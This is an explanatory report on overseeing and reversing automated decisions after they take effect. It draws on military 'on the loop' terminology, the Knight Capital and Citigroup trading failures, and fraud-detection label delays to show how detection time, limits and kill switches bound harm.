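# Reviewing and reversing machine-speed decisions after they take effect

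## What it means to oversee a decision after it has taken effect

Retrospective review is any examination of an automated decision after it has taken effect. Banks, online platforms, trading venues and government agencies rely on it because their computers act faster than people can check. A fraud model declines a card payment while the customer stands at the till. A classifier removes a video seconds after upload. Trading software sends and cancels orders within a fraction of a second. A benefits agency's program calculates a debt and posts the letter. An AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps, with its own access to files or accounts) pays an invoice or deletes a folder. People get involved afterwards, if at all. They check samples, answer alerts, hear appeals, investigate, undo what they can and sometimes fine the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the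 system and is responsible for it.

The usual terms for human oversight describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, picks an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody supervises it.

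### Where the terms came from

The term "on the loop" comes from military planning and the dispute over autonomous weapons. An early use appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 programme for unmanned aircraft that looked ahead to 2047. The *Flight Plan* used the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of decision-making, and predicted that computers would cut one turn of the loop to micro- or nanoseconds. People would then increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The plan also called for them to keep the power to override the aircraft instantaneously during the mission. These aims are hard to reconcile, because nobody can interrupt a decision that takes a microsecond. By the time a supervisor interrupts the mission, the aircraft has already made some number of decisions.

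Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on "killer robots", classified weapons by how much control humans have over them. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input. The report also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person was out of the loop in practice. The C-RAM, a gun system that US forces first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, gave reason for this concern. The report quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who put the operator's time for a veto at half a second.

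The Pentagon's 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, even when an operator can override it. The Department of Defense describes the directive's standard for human involvement as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the department's policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

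The phrase has since entered American doctrine. Targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describe present practice as "human in the loop" and envision future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. President Trump has ordered a new version of the weapons directive, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

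"Monitoring" is an ambiguous term, since a person can monitor a system without any power over it. Human Rights Watch encountered this ambiguity in 2012 with the Mantis, a German gun system that fires within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target. Its operator "only has to monitor" the process, and the group could not tell from its sources whether monitoring included a veto.

### Two kinds of supervision under one name

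In the weapons debate, being on the loop meant watching an action as it happened and being able to stop it. Writers on AI in general use the term more loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and sets no limit on when they may do so. That description covers both a safety driver with a foot over the brake and a bank investigator who opens a file three weeks after the payment went through.

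The driver can prevent the crash, but the investigator can only act after the payment, by getting the money back, making someone pay for the loss, or changing how the bank treats the next payment. The investigator's main advantage over the driver is having more time, and sometimes the investigator also knows how things turned out.

Chiodo and colleagues formalize how limited even live supervision can be. They model a human-machine system as an "oracle machine", which in the theory of computation is a program that at certain points queries an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. A query is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and halting the program does not count as an output. If the program makes no real queries, the person is doing what they call trivial monitoring. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route, which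 the driver can take or ignore but has no part in shaping.

A stop button is less useful once a decision has taken effect. If a bank has already declined someone's payment, pressing the button does nothing for that person and protects only later customers.

### From the decision to its correction

Suppose an online marketplace uses a program to suspend sellers who look like fraudsters, and the program suspends an honest shoe shop. The program makes the decision when the shop's risk score crosses a threshold. The decision takes effect at once, removing the shop's listings and freezing its takings. The next step is detection, when somebody notices that something may be wrong. The shop may complain, an employee may find the case in a routine check of past suspensions, or an alarm may go off because suspensions have doubled since the morning. A person with access to the facts then judges whether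 the suspension was a mistake. Detection and judgment can both take a long time, because evidence of whether a decision was right sometimes emerges weeks or months later.

What happens next can take four forms:

- Stopping: the marketplace switches the program off or repairs it. The time from the first wrong suspension until the program makes no more of them is the time to stop.
- Reversal: the marketplace restores the account and releases the money, so that the shop is back where it was.
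- Compensation: the marketplace pays for harm that it cannot undo, such as a lost Christmas season, or the loss moves to another party such as an insurer.
- Punishment: a regulator or court penalises the marketplace.

None of these can replace the others. Stopping the program leaves the shoe shop suspended. Reversal is complete only if nothing irreparable happened in the meantime, and a shop that went bankrupt in November gains little from a restored account in January. A fine is useful because it makes this operator and others more careful, but it doesn't help the shop unless the money goes to the victims. Everything done after the decision takes effect depends on someone detecting the error. If the shop's owner gives up without complaining and nobody picks the case for a check, the suspension stands and the marketplace's records wrongly count the shop as a fraudster.

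Restoring the shoe shop corrects one decision but not the rule that produced it. If the program suspended the shop because a sudden rise in orders looks like fraud, it will also suspend the next shop whose orders jump, and a marketplace could grant appeals for years without fixing the cause. Conversely, an engineer who corrects the threshold protects future sellers, but honest sellers who were already suspended stay suspended unless someone goes back through the old cases to find them.

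*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its framework for human oversight. In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, they use evidence from many cases to recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. The paper's worked example is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who spots a false result corrects the report for that patient. If the errors form a pattern, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. A separate compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts.

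These definitions barely cover harm that has already happened. Real-time oversight acts before harm occurs and systemic oversight prevents more of it, so neither may help a patient whose scan the tool misread last month, before anyone saw the pattern. The hospital needs a record of each past output and the version of the tool that produced it, or staff may fix the tool without knowing which patients to call back.

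### Why operators give up prior approval

The plainest reason to review a decision after it takes effect is that there is often too little time to review it before. Human Rights Watch describes how Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket, recommends a response and waits for an operator's command to fire. The operator must decide almost instantly or the interceptor is useless, so the approval is barely distinguishable from a reflex. Card payments would likewise be too slow to be useful if a bank clerk had to approve each one.

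Too many decisions at once can also prevent people from approving each one beforehand. Before 2023, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets by themselves, though never human targets, in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for approval, while a saturation attack brings more missiles than a crew can deal with one by one, even if there would have been enough time to deal with any one of them alone.

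Outside war, the problem with reviewing a large volume of decisions is mostly the cost of staff. Suppose a hypothetical platform's software makes a million decisions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Approving every decision in advance would take about 8,300 hours a day, or more than a thousand people working full eight-hour shifts without a break. Checking one decision in a hundred afterwards would take about ten people. This difference in staffing explains much of the appeal of later review.

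The two arrangements also put the burden on different people. Prior approval slows down everyone, including the large majority whose payments or posts are fine. Later review lets that majority through at once, but the few people the system treats wrongly have to live with the error until somebody corrects it. That can be reasonable if errors are rare and easy to undo, but it is much worse if a single error can make someone lose their home.

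### Why prior approval is a doubtful yardstick

Treating approval in advance as real oversight and later review as a substitute assumes that people are good at approving decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. The rest emphasize the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm or require that human input be "meaningful".

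Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, he writes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies cause harm as a result, by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty or contested tools and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto junior staff. Chiodo and colleagues connect this to the researcher M. C. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure and the machine stays in service.

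One reason for the failure is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is unreliable or wrong in a particular case. Singer saw it in the C-RAM's operators, few of whom were willing to challenge the system's decisions, which they took to be better than their own. Office workers defer in the same way. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poor at watching passively for long periods, and that employers make this worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the machine's output. Explanations from the system do not guarantee that the reviewer understands it. Chiodo and colleagues also cite work by Sele and Chugunova which suggests that putting a human in the loop makes people more willing to use an AI system but may make the results less accurate.

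The habit of approving decisions without reading them is hard to break because it looks like good work. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a clerk who approves everything unread is also right 99 times in 100, and is faster than the clerks who read. A manager who looks at speed and overall accuracy will see an excellent employee, even though the clerk has caught none of the errors that the job exists solely to catch.

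Green wants to move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and then win public approval. He does not conclude that governments should abandon either human oversight or algorithms, and he acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants.

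His critique applies only partly to retrospective review, because he uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment of a decision, such as a judge's choice whether to follow a risk score before releasing a defendant. Someone who reviews the release a year later may know whether the defendant came back to court, can compare the case with hundreds of others, and does not have to decide while a court waits. These advantages suggest that later review can sometimes catch what approval in advance would miss.

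Other parts of the critique also apply to later review. A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may defer to it just as the clerk did, and has an extra motive to do so, because overturning the decision means admitting a mistake and perhaps paying compensation. An appeals office can also give an agency false comfort as easily as an approval button can.

### When review counts as control

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that writers commonly invoke human oversight without specifying which human reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. It also warns against confusing accountability with transparency, and calls transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". The phrase applies to an operator that logs its wrong decisions but changes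 nothing.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is still feasible.

For a decision that has already taken effect, feasibility is the hardest of these to secure, because it can disappear even when everyone does their job properly. An investigator of a mistaken missile strike may have complete records, ample time and full authority, but cannot reverse the strike and can only help control the next one. A bank that spots a wrongly declined payment within the hour can usually correct the error for that customer and prevent it for later ones. Most automated decisions fall between these two cases, and for each kind, the question is what must be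 true for later review to count as control and not only as a record of what went wrong.

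## How much harm is done before anyone can stop it: Knight Capital

Later review can control a system only if the harm builds up slowly enough for people to catch it. The harm that a faulty system does before anyone stops it depends on r, the number of wrong decisions it makes per minute, on h, the average harm of each, and on T, the time to stop in minutes:

H = r × h × T

T is the sum of three delays: the time taken to detect that something is wrong, to diagnose the cause and to act. The operator may then be able to reverse some share v of the harm H, leaving a loss of (1 − v) × H.

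Suppose a marketplace's faulty program suspends two honest sellers an hour, and each suspension costs the seller $500. A day's delay costs sellers $24,000. If the marketplace can afford to pay out $100,000, its staff have 100 hours to stop the program. More generally, if a program makes r wrong decisions a minute, each doing h dollars of harm, and L is the largest loss the operator or its victims can absorb, people have L ÷ (r × h) minutes to stop it. If they need longer, they will be too slow to keep the loss within L, however competent they are.

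The formula assumes a constant rate and constant harm, but real failures are less regular. It also leaves out harm that continues after the stop, such as the harm to a shop that is still suspended. It is still useful for sorting safeguards by what they change.

| Safeguard | What it lowers |
|---|---|
| Second person checks new software before release | The chance that wrong decisions start |
| Limit on duplicate orders, or on orders per second | Rate of wrong decisions |
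| Limit on the size or price of a single order | Harm of each |
| Automatic alert | Time to detect |
| Standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate later | Time to diagnose, which no longer delays the stop |
| Kill switch | Time to act |
| Limit on total exposure that blocks further orders | The total, whatever the cause |
| Cancelling trades afterwards | The operator's remaining loss, at the expense of its trading partners |

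### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its failure is unusually well documented because the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. The account below follows the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

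Knight sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which split each "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had once done this. A counter added up the shares already bought or sold and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

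In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July its technicians installed the new version on a few servers a day, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.

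From about 8:01 that morning, some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system at Knight to send automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they came in. Anyone who had followed up the first would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm.

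When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to some 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 executions per parent order.

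Knight's staff took much longer to diagnose the problem than to detect it. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of positions build up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when volumes were high. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them.

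Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and left its technology team to look for the fault while SMARS was still trading. Trying to stop the errors sooner, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was still on those servers and began to process incoming orders in the same way, which raised the rate of wrong decisions.

### What each minute cost

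When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had never meant to buy. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own buying had pushed up many prices, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) attributed the losses to Knight having to sell the overvalued shares at a lower price. Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) gives the firm's final count of the losses as $461.1 million, plus a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position.

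Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. In the model's terms, it made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each. A single loss of that size would not have worried a firm like Knight. The actual rates varied over the 45 minutes, partly because of the failed repair.

Knight had already survived a smaller accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices to the market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. On 1 August it lost that much every 44 seconds on average. To keep the loss that small, a person would have had to notice the positions, find a colleague with the authority to shut down SMARS and persuade them to do it in less than a minute. Knight could not rely on that, so it needed an automatic control.

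A faster human response would still have prevented much of the loss. If Knight had cut SMARS off from the market after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million, assuming losses accrued at the average rate. Its staff could have done this without knowing what was wrong with the system. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

A quick disconnection may interrupt customers' business over a false alarm. Suppose that shutting SMARS down without cause would have cost Knight $100,000 a minute in lost business. Against a possible loss of $10.2 million a minute, shutting it down is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds about 1 percent. A technician is unlikely to do that calculation in the middle of a crisis, especially if colleagues will blame whoever interrupts trading for nothing. It is easier for a firm to decide beforehand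 when a system should be shut down, and to put that decision in writing.

### Why most of the trades stood

Knight's losses would have been much smaller if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. Knight wanted many of them cancelled, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), a campaign group's commentary on a Wall Street Journal report. US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price was far enough from normal, so a trader's mistake is not sufficient grounds.

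The test had become stricter after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC told Congress that the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel trades in 286 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 percent or more away from the last price before the fall. The exchanges chose the 60 percent threshold after the crash. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, later testified that the process had not been clear or transparent to traders.

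The exchanges then fixed the thresholds in advance. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change Amending Rule 128* (2010) sets out the New York Stock Exchange's version. If an event affects 20 or more stocks within five minutes, the exchange cancels trades at prices at least 30 percent away from a reference price taken from shortly before the event. Traders cannot appeal, because so many trades may be involved that the decision must be immediate and final. The exchange may still depart from the thresholds if its own systems malfunction, but expressly not if a user's do.

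Lower thresholds applied when a sudden price move triggered a pause in trading: 10 percent for stocks priced up to $25, 5 percent for those up to $50 and 3 percent for those above $50. They covered only the trade that triggered the pause and any trades made between then and the start of the pause. In the 2010 version, a pause could not begin before 9:45, fifteen minutes after Knight's trouble started.

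Most of Knight's trades were too close to normal prices to be cancelled. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The exchange cancelled trades in six stocks. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists them with their cut-off prices. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. The exchange cancelled trades in it at $4.68 or more, which is 30 percent above $3.60. A purchase at $4.67 stood, although Knight had overpaid by only a cent less per share than at $4.68.

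Cancelling a trade gives one side its money back at the expense of the other, which may already have acted on the trade. Suppose a dealer sold 1,000 Wizzard shares to Knight at $5 and bought 1,000 from someone else at $4.50 to cover the sale, making $500. The exchange cancels the sale because its price is above the cut-off, but the purchase stands. If the price then falls back to $3.60, the dealer holds shares worth $900 less than they cost. Traders who fear this may stop trading when prices move sharply, which is when others most need someone to trade with. Firm rules on cancellation give traders some of the certainty that payment finality gives to people who receive payments.

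Letting the trades stand also does harm. Investors who happened to buy a stock while Knight was driving it up paid too much, and those who sold gained. But cancelling all of Knight's trades would have moved most of its losses to people who had no control over its software. Schapiro defended the outcome at a securities-industry meeting, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes and said the firm needed to be able to bear them itself.

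The exchanges have since moved further towards preventing erroneous trades. In 2013 they introduced price bands, which keep trades from executing too far from a stock's recent price. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) allowed Cboe BZX to drop most reviews of erroneous trades during normal hours. Cboe BZX delayed the change so that other exchanges could adopt matching rules. Trades during normal hours now stand except in a few cases, such as when the bands do not cover the stock. A firm that repeated Knight's mistake under these rules could expect to have even fewer of its trades cancelled.

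### Limits that do not wait for a person

The main American safeguard against such accidents was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most firms had to comply from July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

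Knight had a $2 million limit on total positions in the 33 Account, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The firm knew how to build an automatic cut-off, because one of its trading groups had one that shut down certain strategies when they reached their loss limits.

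A much looser limit would also have helped. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. If its software had blocked new orders once those positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 40 seconds with a loss of around $7 million, assuming the same percentage. Smaller positions would probably have moved prices less, so the loss might have been even smaller. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault, so it would have worked equally well if the fault had been in another program.

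Knight's own reviews had missed all this. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. After the October 2011 accident, Knight changed the system that had used the test data but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as the fault had cost every 70 seconds, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

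The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. The UK has its own version in the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), where the chapter is marked as last updated in October 2025. In the United States, after Knight's failure, the industry proposed kill switches operated by the exchanges, so that stopping the orders would not depend on the firm in trouble.

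A kill switch shortens only the time it takes to act, because a person or program still has to decide to use it. Cancelling the orders already waiting at the exchanges would have done little by itself, because SMARS would have sent new ones immediately. Knight also had to stop SMARS from sending orders.

The EU regulation also requires a firm's monitoring systems to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. Exchanges have the same limit for their own monitoring because, according to the companion rules on EUR-Lex, alerts must be as close to instant as technically possible to be effective. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000. The firm must then respond to the alert "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and most of Knight's 45 minutes would have come after the first alert was due.

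### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a minute-by-minute account that includes nearly every kind of safeguard.

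The approval step, where a person was properly in the loop, failed first. At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that the software allowed a trader to dismiss. One of these should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed no figure because a data feed was down. The missing data also made another field show minus 58 million, close to the number the trader expected to see. A final box showed the true remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

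The automatic limits did better. "Hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, removed $248 billion of orders from the basket. Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion. It then began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small slices spread over the day, and other controls suspended $163 billion of that during trading. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, well under 1 percent of the original basket. Citigroup lost $48 million in just under 14 minutes, or about $3.5 million a minute. Selling in slices is an ordinary way to execute a large order, but here it also limited how fast the harm grew.

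The system detected the problem quickly, but human monitoring contributed almost nothing to stopping it. Within six seconds of the orders arriving, the system had generated 284 alerts about their size. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate any. The covering team was busy telephoning other desks and reading the newswires to answer clients' questions about why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used a system that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks. That team emailed its concerns at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

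The trader found the error at 09:07, when a risk screen showed an $800 million position in the wrong direction. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and lasted until 09:10:30. If the covering team had acted on the alerts and cancelled the orders by 09:00, the loss at the average rate would have been about $12 million.

A limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the loss. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never extended it to London. Staff had also loosened a control that suspended a stock's orders if its price moved too far. They raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the accident.

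The two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million in May 2024, after discounts for settling. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed the main gaps long before the fines, and within two weeks of the accident London had the $4 billion limit too. That limit is still almost 70 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell, so a $3 billion error would pass it, and the other limits or a person would have to catch it.

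## When the truth about a decision arrives late: card fraud

Knight and Citigroup could see their errors on a screen within minutes. A bank that approves a payment with a stolen card usually sees nothing wrong, because the payment looks like thousands of legitimate ones. It finds out when the cardholder reads a statement and complains, which may take months. A decision's ground-truth label is the record, established later, of whether the decision was right, and the wait for it is the label delay. In the formula H = r × h × T, label delay lengthens the time to detect, sometimes so much that the other parts of T hardly matter.

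### From request to approval

When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal or website asks the bank that issued the card to authorize the payment. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the usual sequence of checks, based on the system of a payment company they worked with. The first checks cover the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules, which are short if-then statements, then refuse obvious frauds, such as any online payment to an unsecured website. The system approves whatever passes both stages, and only afterwards compares the payment with the cardholder's habits, such as average spending or the place of the last purchase. More rules and a statistical model then score how suspicious the payment looks, and investigators telephone the cardholders whose payments score highest.

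A company can also run the model before the payment goes through, if the model is fast enough. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Ant International, which processes payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and small merchants. When a request comes in, the system retrieves up to 300 of the user's past payments, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The record of each payment includes its amount, its age and twelve features describing the payment, the device and the network. A neural network uses this history to score the risk of fraud between 0 and 1. Scoring takes 46.66 milliseconds on average, and about 80 or less for 99 percent of payments. The whole process has a limit of 250 milliseconds.

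The score becomes a decision when the system compares it with a threshold. Ant sets its threshold through an "intervention budget" of 0.5 percent, so out of a million payments the system intervenes in the 5,000 with the highest scores and lets the rest through. The budget caps how many customers the system bothers, but the system still intervenes in only 5,000 payments per million even when fraud rises.

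### Three months for an answer

Ant learns that it approved a fraud when a bank reports it or when the cardholder disputes the payment and gets the money back, which is a chargeback. Han and colleagues measured how long these labels took to arrive for payments made in April and May 2026:

| Days after the payment | Share of all fraud labels | Share of fraud chargebacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | 64.1% |
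| 60 | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| 90 | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| 120 | 98.3% | 99.4% |

The first 95 percent of the fraud labels took 95 days to arrive, about 33 million times as long as the 250 milliseconds allowed for the decision.

The true delays are somewhat longer, because the percentages count only labels that had arrived by 26 October, 148 days after the last payments in May. They leave out frauds that cardholders reported later and frauds that nobody ever reports, which the company records as honest payments.

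The system keeps making decisions before the fraud labels arrive. Ant's figures imply that it handled around 730,000 payments a day in the summer of 2026. By the time two-thirds of the labels for a given day have come in, the system has made another 22 million decisions, none of which could use the remaining third.

Banks can block a card as soon as an investigator confirms one fraud on it, which stops further fraud sooner than waiting for a complaint. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly cards were blocked on a working system some years ago. Only 1 percent of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. It took a week to ten days to block the large majority. Thieves tend to use a card quickly, and about two-thirds of the cards had four more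 transactions within a day of the first fraud.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether payments made during this wait could help detect fraud. A system that has to decide at the till can use only what the cardholder did before, but a reviewer who opens the case the next day can also look at what happened afterwards. If a card always used in Belgium suddenly pays for a meal in Thailand, and all the payments after that are also in Thailand, the cardholder is probably on holiday. A rapid series of further purchases may instead make fraud more likely. The researchers trained one model on past payments only and another on payments from both before and after the one in question, and the second detected fraud better. Its result comes too late to stop the payment being reviewed but can be used to stop the next one.

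### Declined payments have no label

If the system declines a payment, the payment never happens, so nobody can dispute it and no label arrives. This is the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

Suppose that 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the system declines 500 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent and 440 are legitimate. The bank will eventually hear about most of the 140 frauds it approved. It won't learn which of the declined payments were legitimate unless customers complain, because its records don't distinguish them from the frauds. If a manager judges the system by chargebacks alone, a stricter threshold will always look like an improvement, and declining every payment will look best because it produces no chargebacks.

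Selective labels also affect the next model, because a bank trains it on payments with known outcomes, and most of those are payments the last model approved. If the last model declined nearly all payments at a certain kind of shop, the bank has hardly any evidence that those customers were honest, and the new model may repeat the mistake.

The solution is to let some suspicious payments through and see which turn out to be bad. Ant did this for its small merchants when it compared three models, assigning payments to them at random. From 8 June to 2 August 2026, the models scored payments but did not intervene, so the payments they would have stopped went ahead and could be labelled. The new model placed 29.8 percent of all the payments that turned out to be bad among the 0.5 percent it scored as riskiest, compared with 7.4 percent for the older model it was meant to replace and 16.5 percent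 for a third model.

In the second stage, from 3 August to 14 October, each model made real decisions with the same 0.5 percent budget. With equal budgets, neither model could reduce chargebacks simply by declining more payments than the other. The new model's chargeback rate was 28 percent lower than the old one's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 to 42 percent.

The first stage is the better test of how well the models recognise fraud, and the second shows how their decisions affect losses. The second-stage figure is also less complete, because Ant counted chargebacks only up to 25 October, 11 to 83 days after the payments, when many labels for the most recent payments had not yet arrived. Random assignment makes the comparison fair as long as labels arrive equally fast for all three models. If the new model was best at catching fraud that people report quickly, its advantage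 would shrink as the slower reports came in.

For eight weeks in the first stage, Ant let through frauds that its models could have stopped. The stage also did not remove selective labels entirely, because any payment that failed an earlier check, such as one with a wrong PIN, would still have had no outcome to observe.

### A hundred phone calls a day

Investigators can find out much sooner whether some payments were fraudulent by calling cardholders. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues proposed a way to combine these early answers with those that arrive later. In a 2017 paper, they tested it on more than 75 million online card payments from a three-year period.

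The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. For each card, the investigators label all the recent payments as fraudulent or honest, and the system can use these labels the same evening. One of the datasets had about 180,000 payments a day, so these checks cover a tiny share of them. For all other payments, the system waits a fixed number of days and then treats any that nobody has disputed as honest.

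The quick labels are recent but unrepresentative, because the model itself chose the riskiest cards for checking. The slow labels cover nearly all approved payments but may describe tricks that fraudsters have already given up. If engineers pool the two, the slow labels swamp the quick ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each and averaged their estimates of the probability of fraud:

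P = ½ × P(quick labels) + ½ × P(slow labels)

The combination found more fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day than a single model trained on the pooled labels. It was also less affected by sudden change. The researchers joined data from months that were far apart to imitate an abrupt shift in how people spend and steal. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7 percent for the combination and by 12.5 percent for a model trained only on slow labels.

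A model trained only on the investigators' answers was good at picking the riskiest cards but the worst at ranking payments in general, because it had seen few ordinary ones. The researchers also tried a standard statistical correction for unrepresentative samples, which gives less weight to overrepresented kinds of cases. This made the alerts worse, because the overrepresented cases were the likely frauds, which the model most needed to learn from.

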